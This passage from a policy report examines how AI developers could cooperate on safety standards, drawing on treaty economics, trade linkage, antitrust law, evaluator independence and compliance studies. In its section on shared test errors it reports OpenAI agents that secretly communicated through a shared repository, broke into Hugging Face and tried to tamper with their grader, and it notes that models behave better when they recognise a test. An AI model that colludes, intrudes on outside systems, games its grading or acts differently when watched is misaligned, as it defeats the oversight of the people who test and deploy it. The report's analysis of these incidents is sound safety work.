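Countries that share a fishery or an atmosphere face the same difficulty, since no court can force them to keep an agreement. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that a treaty can achieve little when many countries share the resource and each is free to join or leave.

In his basic model, N identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. If country i cuts qᵢ and all countries together cut Q, country i gets a net benefit of

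wQ − cqᵢ²/2,

where w is the value to each country of a unit cut anywhere, and c determines how quickly the cost of cutting rises. A country acting alone cuts w/c, because it ignores the benefit to others. If all countries cooperated, each would cut N times as much. Countries that sign a treaty choose the cuts that are best for the signatories as a group.

Barrett's *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, gives an example with ten countries. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, each country gets a payoff of 3,800 without a treaty, for a total of 38,000. Full cooperation would yield 200,000, but the only stable treaty has three members. Each member gets 4,600, while each of the seven outsiders gets 6,200. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining instead of 6,200, so it stays out. The total is 57,200, only 12 percent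 of the way from no treaty to full cooperation.

When a member leaves a treaty, the remaining members punish it by cutting pollution less. This threat is credible because cutting less is in their own interest, but for the same reason it is weak. In Barrett's second model, countries repeat the game indefinitely and cannot use punishments that they would later agree to call off. Treaties also do poorly in that model when many countries share the resource.

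The number of parties matters a great deal. With the same formula, a stable treaty has three members whether there are three countries or a hundred:

| Number of parties | Stable treaty members | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 3 | 100% |
| **4** | 3 | 67% |
| **6** | 3 | 32% |
| **10** | 3 | 12% |
| **100** | 3 | 0.1% |

If only three or four developers can build the most dangerous models, an agreement among them could achieve much of the possible benefit. The same agreement achieves less as more developers catch up. The figures depend on Barrett's formula, which assumes that the parties are identical and their efforts add up. Under other assumptions, he found that any number of countries might sign, from none to all, but that a large number sign only when cooperation gains them little.

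Real treaties with few members can use harsher threats. Barrett's example in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the report's last chapter, is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada, agreed to ban hunting seals at sea and to give Japan and Canada a share of the skins taken on land. Officials of one country could board another's ships. If the parties could not settle a violation, any of them could end the treaty, and the return to unlimited hunting would have hurt all four.

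Three or four AI laboratories could copy the inspections and perhaps the payments. The threat to end the agreement would be harder to copy, because much of the damage from ending a safety agreement would fall on people who had never signed it.

### Whether high compliance is good news

States seem to keep most of their treaties despite these difficulties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that it is reasonable to assume states generally intend to comply. Governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and officials then follow them routinely because reconsidering every decision would take too much time. Chayes and Chayes present this as a useful assumption and say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance well enough to prove it.

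Chayes and Chayes attribute most treaty breaches to unclear language, a lack of money or expertise, and social or economic changes that governments could not control. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, so states seldom use them. Chayes and Chayes would rather have treaty members settle disputes over how to interpret the text, help those that lack the capacity to comply, and make everyone's conduct more visible. They expect a level of compliance that the members find acceptable, rather than perfect compliance.

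Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but doubt that it proves much, because states can choose treaties that require little of them and then comply without any threat of punishment. They illustrate this with an imaginary school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras that rehearse 75 percent less than before make no more mistakes at concerts than others. She overlooks the possibility that those orchestras switched to easier music.

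The key measure is therefore a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. Threatening just two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, even a threat to retaliate forever cannot enforce a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

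Depth is close to what this report calls effect, though a deep treaty can still fail if states ignore it. A treaty can also fail despite perfect compliance if its demands are wrong. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the International Whaling Convention stayed within their quotas, but whale populations collapsed because the quotas were too high.

Developers' conduct partly supports both sides. Anthropic's uncertainty over Claude Opus 4 shows how a developer could break a safety rule without meaning to, which fits Chayes and Chayes. A better test might have prevented such a breach. Anthropic's 2026 change to its pause pledge fits Downs and colleagues, because the company gave up the promise that could have cost it most. Developers that write their own frameworks are also freer than states at a negotiation to choose demands they can easily meet. Better tests and clearer rules will probably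 prevent honest mistakes, but they give a developer no reason to accept a delay that would cost it billions of dollars in sales.

### Linking safety to trade

Governments could respond to a safety violation by withholding something the offender wants, such as trade, rather than by relaxing their own safety standards. Political scientists call this issue linkage. The best-known case is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

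The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between its members and outsiders in CFCs and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose those markets, and its factories could not profit by selling members the goods that members had stopped making. A fund helps developing countries pay to phase out CFCs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol.

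In his FAO report, Barrett doubted that the treaty had changed as much as it seemed to. He cited an American government estimate that complying would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. Even if no other country had complied, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion, or about 65 times the cost. The treaty was therefore shallow for the United States, in Downs and colleagues' sense. Trade restrictions may have mattered more to countries with less to gain.

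The economist William Nordhaus tested the idea on a harder problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his proposed club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Covering every product, not just those whose manufacture causes pollution, makes the tariff simple to administer and hurts outsiders more. In his model of 15 regions, no club that cuts emissions substantially is stable without such a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent is enough to bring every region in. At $50, the club needs a tariff of about 5 percent to achieve most of the possible gain, and at $100, even a 10 percent tariff fails to attract strong participation.

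The carbon price corresponds to the cost of acting on a safety test's results. A small trade penalty could persuade a government to make its developers run tests and publish the scores. Persuading the same government to keep its leading developer's best model off the market for a year might take a far larger penalty.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy. If cutting off trade with a large economy would cost the club's members more than they would gain when it gave in, that economy has good reason to doubt their threat. Barrett suggested separate but linked agreements on individual gases, so that difficulty agreeing on one gas would not delay progress on the others. Governments could similarly agree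 on rules against stealing model weights before they agreed on when a developer must stop training.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies issue linkage to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had written minimum safety standards into its law and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which would make it harder for foreign inspectors to learn a laboratory's secrets. The proposal does not cover AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

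A certified country would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. It could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. The plan borrows from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

Under one version of the standards, countries would license the development of models that take more than 10²⁴ calculations to train, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The regulator could therefore stop a dangerous project before it produced a model, which matters most when later punishment cannot undo the harm.

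Enforcement usually has its own free-rider problem, since every country would rather leave the burden of punishing an offender to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their law to remain certified. Punishment would then follow automatically unless countries acted together to prevent it.

They also warn that the arrangement could collapse if an important country left. Suppose AI trade is worth 40 to each country and following the standards costs 20. A certified country can sell everywhere and earns 20 after costs. An uncertified country avoids the cost but can sell only outside the club. If the club covers 60 percent of the world market, staying out is worth 16, so countries prefer to join. If a country with 20 percent of the market leaves, the club covers only 40 percent and staying out is worth 24, which gives the remaining members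 a reason to leave too.

The United States or China could probably start such a collapse, and neither signed the Paris declaration in November 2026. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could join first and let the trade rules attract others. In the example, however, a founding group with less than half the market would give outsiders no reason to join.

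Inspectors would also have trouble deciding which goods contain foreign AI. The Montreal Protocol's members considered restricting imports that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer would find it at least as hard to tell whether engineers had used an uncertified model to design a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that export controls would have to evolve.

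### Who controls chips, cloud services and markets

The private gatekeepers described earlier can refuse to serve a careless developer, but only a state can close a national market to it.

| What a careless developer needs | Who can withhold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips** | States, through export controls | Chips already sold keep working |
| **Cloud computing** | Cloud companies, or states that regulate them | The developer can change provider or build its own data centre |
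| **Customers in a country** | That country's government | People can still download open models |
| **Access to another developer's model** | The developer that owns the model, and its government | The largest rivals have models of their own |

Restricting chip sales is the most promising way to pressure developers because few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a developer cannot train a leading model without them. Chipmakers could refuse a sale on their own, but they would lose the revenue, and Nvidia's chief executive opposed even a joint public and private regulator. Governments can ban the sale for every chipmaker under their control.

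Export controls on AI chips encourage safety only if a country can get the chips by complying with safety standards. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly for military reasons. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be necessary for buying such chips but not sufficient, because governments would continue to restrict exports for other reasons. Export controls give a Chinese developer no reason to follow the safety standard if it would be refused the chips anyway.

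Governments can also use these powers against careful developers in their own country. In June 2026, American export controls shut Anthropic's customers out of two models within days. An agreement between developers could not have forced that on a company that objected.

Cloud computing is the only source of leverage in the table that some leading developers have over others. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon also rent data centres to AI companies while building models themselves. Google could make safety tests a condition of service. But if all three refused to serve the same developer, competition authorities might treat it as an illegal boycott. A law requiring data centre operators to check for a licence would reduce that risk, and a regulator would decide which developers could be served, instead of a competitor that stood to gain from refusing them.

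## When the supplier of the test is also a competitor

A company can use a safety standard against its rivals without refusing to serve any of them. The standard may be more expensive for them to meet than for the company that wrote it, or it may focus on faults that their models have but the company's don't. A start-up that gets a free test from Google or Anthropic therefore has some reason to be suspicious, even if the test is good.

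### The burden on smaller firms

If meeting a standard costs every developer the same amount, an expense equal to 0.1 percent of a large developer's revenue would be 10 percent of revenue for a developer one-hundredth its size. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a large firm might welcome such an expense. A firm that tries to drive out its rivals by cutting prices loses money first and may never earn it back. If it raises their costs instead, they have to charge more or sell less straight away. The large firm can gain from this even if its own costs also rise and its rivals stay in business.

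In the example, the small developer might have been making a profit of 8. The standard turns this into a loss of 2, and the developer closes. If the large developer picks up 30 of its rival's 100 in sales, and half of that is profit, it gains 15, which is more than the 10 it spends on the standard. It would support the standard even if the standard made nobody safer.

A small American coal company made this kind of accusation in the 1960s. It said the miners' union and the large mining companies had agreed to impose the same high wages on every mine, which would hurt small companies most because they used fewer machines and more labour. The Supreme Court held in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that such an agreement could break antitrust law.

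Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), voiced a similar suspicion about AI on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for developers to slow down together. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said, according to Mondaq. "Moat" is business slang for anything that keeps competitors out. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

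Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules. But Cohere signed the Paris declaration two months later, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, so he may have objected only to who writes the rules.

*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece, applies the argument about fixed costs to audits, which a large company can afford and a start-up can't, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does. It argues that Meta has the most to lose because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. But the piece also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have never had a profitable year, so Meta could pay for audits more easily than they could. A standard would hurt Meta more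 if it required something that open models cannot offer, such as a way to recall them.

A size threshold protects small firms from the fixed costs of compliance. California's SB 53 reserves many of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If compliance cost $10 million, a developer just over the threshold would pay about 2 percent of its revenue, and smaller ones would avoid most of the expense. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and when one release can harm everybody, exempting it may undo much of the public's protection.

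Testing costs can also depend on risk. Every developer could run a cheap screening test, and only models that showed dangerous abilities would need the full evaluation. If screening cost 0.2 and the full evaluation cost 10, most small developers with revenue of 100 would pay 0.2 percent of their revenue. A small developer with a dangerous model would still pay about 10 percent, but its model could do as much harm as a large company's.

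Free tools such as Inspect and Petri help small firms most because they reduce a fixed cost. A supplier that wanted to burden start-ups would have little reason to give its software away. It could do them more harm by influencing the rules on what developers must do after a test result. A two-month delay costs any developer about a sixth of a year's sales, but a start-up with enough cash for three months might not survive it. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps to set a danger threshold also influences when a competitor's model can go on sale.

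### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Joint safety testing would probably come under the rule of reason. A joint pause is legally riskier, because companies that agree to hold back their products are restricting output, as a cartel does.

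Companies cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition is unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

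Courts have also seen safety standards misused. In 1971 an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a question to the society about a design sold by a new rival, Hydrolevel. The committee's chairman, who had helped with the question, wrote a reply implying the design was unsafe, and the executive's company used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable in 1982.

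The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some cooperation legal protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government in advance can be made to pay only actual damages instead of triple. A 2004 amendment covers standards bodies with open procedures, though not the companies that take part in them. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

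The government also had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July, according to aicentral.

Amodei wrote in September that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no waiver and had already been talking about safety for several weeks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked for a meeting by 17 September, and that the administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyber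 threats. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Few antitrust specialists seem to support an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety doesn't need one because the law does not forbid it. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, but it says they come from across the political spectrum.

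### Sharing a method and agreeing on a date

Two developers can share a way of measuring manipulation and still each decide what to sell and when, but if they agree that neither will release a model before March, their customers lose a choice. Mondaq makes roughly this distinction. Since 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department have accepted that companies may share technical information about cyber threats, and reports of flaws in AI models are similar. Talks about release dates or spending on training come much closer to what the law forbids.

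A safety standard can contain rules about how to run a test, such as "count a success if any of ten attempts succeeds," and rules about whether a product goes on sale, such as "delay any model that scores above 30 percent." Competitors can therefore share a test at little legal risk, but they take on more risk when they agree to act on its results. A government can remove much of that risk by writing the delay into law. OpenAI and Anthropic can also lobby for such a law together, because the *Pennington* decision protects joint lobbying even when its purpose is to hurt competitors.

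Private lawsuits are a separate risk. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying customers. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders said similar things.

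Even a weak case can make companies cautious. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 10 million people, they would lose $120 million in a year, which a court would triple to $360 million. Guidance from the Justice Department might persuade the court but would not bind it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also warns companies about risks outside antitrust law, including losing trade secrets and disputes over who is liable for an accident.

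### Who pays the evaluators

A developer that supplies a standard may also choose and pay the people who judge whether models meet it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic pays for this directly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. The companies' press releases did not mention this conflict of interest.

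METR relies on donations. CNBC (2026) reports that donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. It does get early access to models and some free use of them, and it has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies.

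Critics have focused on METR's donors instead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, says that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This gives rivals a reason to ask questions, but it is not evidence that donors have changed any of METR's findings. METR's best-known report was about OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. An equally critical report on Anthropic would do more to reassure OpenAI or Meta.

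### What evaluators can see and publish

Even an evaluator that isn't paid to be lenient may learn little if the developer controls how long it can test. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the conditions evaluators need, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also evaluates models, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

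METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, had six days at OpenAI's offices for the Hugging Face investigation, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). They were reconstructing a past incident, so they could choose which records to read first, whereas an evaluator looking for an unknown fault has to search more widely.

Some evaluators publish their full reports. Other evaluations are mentioned publicly only in the system card, a document the developer issues with a new model, which may give few details. The public knows about SecureBio's four days because AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose their testing conditions and conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps a customer or regulator judge how much weight to put on the result, though it doesn't give the evaluator more time.

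Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power and that only a legal requirement would change this. If an evaluator turns down an offer of four days for testing, it gets no time at all, and the developer can still release the model.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at least two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason.

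In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It gave no details and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

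Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him only verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

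Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. The three fired researchers said in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that other employees could be next.

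The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers cannot prove the company's motive. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule that managers enforce more strictly against critics.

The dismissals may affect evaluations regardless of who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who knows of a problem but is unsure what the rules allow may decide it is safer to keep quiet. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside assessors, and it announced its programme for them in November. A written list of what employees may tell an evaluator would protect the company's secrets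 and the staff, and would make a later dismissal easier to judge.

### Errors that every user of a test shares

A test can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it, and every developer that relies on it will then make the same mistake. For example, the doubtful flaws in EVMbench would have distorted the scores of every model tested on it. OpenZeppelin could find them because OpenAI had published the tasks.

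The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 showed that a fault in the test environment can be more dangerous than a wrong score. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a software repository shared by their test environments and used it to communicate. They then broke into Hugging Face to get information for their task and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

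The American Conservative describes the OpenAI test as internal, so a shared contractor is unlikely to explain both companies' breaches. But a shared contractor could easily cause such a problem if, for example, it ran hacking tests for four developers and left the same internet connection open each time. Models from all four could then reach outside companies' systems, and each developer might at first blame its own model.

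Using different tests avoids this, but it does not always make the public safer. Suppose five developers' models share a dangerous flaw, each test has a 20 percent chance of missing it, and any developer that finds the flaw repairs it. With one shared test, either all five find the flaw or none does, and the chance that none does is 20 percent. If each developer uses its own test and the tests' errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer misses the flaw is about 67 percent.

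| | Chance that at least one developer releases the flaw | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| **One shared test** | 20% | 20% |
| **Five independent tests, findings kept private** | 67% | 0.03% |
| **Five independent tests, findings shared** | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If one dangerous release is enough to harm everybody, five private tests are worse than one shared test unless developers tell one another what they find, in which case the five are far better. Telling a rival about a flaw also resembles the exchange of cyber threat information that American antitrust officials already accept.

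Independent tests may still miss some of the same problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system, and then to many agents acting together. The attack on Hugging Face was carried out by many agents acting together.

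Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Sharing tests may make this worse, because a model may have seen a popular test in its training data. Mallen still thinks there is strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue goals beyond the task. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, considers test results among the best available evidence on whether a model is safe.

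### Designs meant to earn rivals' trust

Anthropic has already handed tools to neutral bodies, giving the Model Context Protocol to a foundation that its rivals help to run and Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. But neutral ownership may not be enough. The engineering society in the Hydrolevel case was also a nonprofit, yet its committee members worked for companies in the market. A neutral body therefore also needs a rule that bars people from deciding questions that affect their employer's competitors. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face this conflict of interest from the start if it relied on engineers from its founding companies.

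Governments are beginning to accredit auditors. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in June 2025 that governments license independent verification organisations to check AI companies against safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without such a system, evaluators might start approving models automatically to keep developers' business. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte put the idea into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, with technical help from Fathom. California passed a version in September, too recently to show whether licensing makes auditors stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the California laws, so the companies being audited have had some influence over the rules for their auditors.

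Licensing auditors does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one. Suppose three licensed auditors each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent and the developer can try all three and publish only the best result, the developer has a 66 percent chance of getting a pass. If somebody else assigns a single auditor, the chance stays at 30 percent.

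An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat supports taking this choice away from the company (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). The factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes together, so the central fund may not explain all of the improvement. The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them.

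No such fund pays for evaluations of leading AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund comes closest, since it supports independent safety research (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). When Anthropic hired Accenture, it said that money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If developers paid into a fund in proportion to their revenue, the firm with revenue of 100 would pay a hundredth of what the firm with 10,000 paid, which would also address the complaint about fixed costs.

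Several organisations have occasionally tested the same model, as the American and British institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doing this for every leading model would take more evaluators than now exist. If five teams each needed 20 business days, testing one after another would delay a release by 100 business days. Testing at the same time would cut the delay to 20, but every leading developer would then need five qualified teams for each release, and the evaluator METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

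## Whether firms that adopt a standard comply with it

With enough evaluators, outsiders could check whether the firms that sign a standard comply with it. They would still find it hard to tell how much the standard had changed the firms' behavior, because the firms most willing to sign may be the ones that were already careful.

Suppose an industry has 50 careful developers, which delay a dangerous model 90 percent of the time, and 50 careless ones, which delay it 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that a new standard changes nobody's behaviour. If 45 careful developers and 5 careless ones join, members will delay dangerous models 82 percent of the time and outsiders 18 percent. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly attribute the difference of 64 percentage points to the standard.

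Firms with bad reputations may join a standard to deflect criticism. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, half are careful and delay 90 percent of the time, and half are careless and delay 10 percent of the time. If 45 careless developers and 5 careful ones join, and membership doubles the careless members' rate to 20 percent, members will delay 27 percent of the time and outsiders 82 percent. The standard has helped, but the comparison makes it look harmful because most members were careless before they joined. Researchers call this selection bias.

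### Commitments to the IMF

Political scientists have debated whether accepting a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) changes how countries behave, or whether the countries that accept it would have complied anyway. A country that joins the IMF can keep some of its existing controls on foreign payments. If it later accepts Article VIII of the IMF's rules, it promises not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions without the IMF's approval. Some countries waited decades to accept, so researchers can compare countries that had made the promise with those that had not.

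Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that countries that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were less likely to restrict payments, even after allowing for economic conditions. She attributed this largely to reputation, since investors may think worse of a government that breaks an explicit legal promise than of one that never made the promise.

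Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that countries tended to accept the IMF commitment when they were ready to comply. In 1960 the IMF's board had asked members to remove their restrictions, as far as possible, before accepting, and to check that they were unlikely to need new ones soon. Von Stein's statistical model estimated the decision to accept and later conduct together, allowing factors that researchers cannot observe, such as a government's private enthusiasm for open markets, to influence both. In this model, the commitment itself seemed to have little effect on conduct.

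Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about those unobserved factors. They matched countries that had accepted with similar countries that had not, and still found that the commitment made a difference. They also argued that a treaty can both attract the countries most likely to comply and constrain their behavior afterward.

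Neither method fully solves the problem. Matching allows only for differences that researchers have measured, and nobody can check von Stein's assumptions about unmeasured differences. A study of AI developers could match companies by revenue and number of safety staff, but not by how worried their leaders are in private.

### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

Industry codes on pollution are easier to study than most, because American factories must report many of their toxic emissions whether or not they join a code. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A few years later the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accident prevention and related matters, and required its members to take part. Members reported their own progress, and in the early years the association had no required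 outside audits or explicit penalties for members that fell short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of Responsible Care members with those of chemical companies outside the program. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. For each facility, they estimated the emissions to expect from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions differed from that estimate.

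Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Toxic emissions were falling across American industry in those years, so comparing only members' emissions before and after they joined could have made the programme look successful.

The companies that joined may have improved slowly because their plants were harder to clean up, for example if they had old equipment. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this difference in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 1988 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants produced about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically similar plants outside the programme.

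To earn an ISO 14001 certificate, a facility has to write an environmental policy, set its own targets, train its staff and show an outside auditor that this system works. It does not have to meet any particular limit on emissions.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash compared certified and uncertified facilities in a group of more than 3,000 that American law classed as major sources of air pollution. They accounted for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance, and modelled its decision to seek a certificate. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did.

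The contrast fits the view that audits make members comply, but the two programmes also differed in other ways.

| | Responsible Care, 1987–1996 | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside audit** | Not required | Required for a certificate |
| **Who joined** | Whole companies, as a condition of belonging to a trade association | Individual facilities that sought a certificate |
| **Industry** | Chemicals | Many industries |
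| **What members promised** | To follow the association's codes | To run a management system with targets they set themselves |

A chemical company that wanted its trade association's help in Washington had to accept Responsible Care, even if its managers had no interest in it. But a facility that paid for an ISO 14001 audit had usually chosen to, and its managers may have been planning to cut pollution anyway. Potoski and Prakash's model reduces the risk of wrongly crediting the standard with those cuts, but only if the model's assumptions hold.

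The experiment with factories in Gujarat is better evidence about auditing, because the researchers chose at random which factories got independent auditors. Researchers could also use Responsible Care to study auditing, by comparing how members and similar non-members changed after the association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

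AI companies do not have to report to anything like the government's pollution register, so researchers rely heavily on what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak its models. A company got a point only if its own publications showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

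The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent (4 indicators). Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

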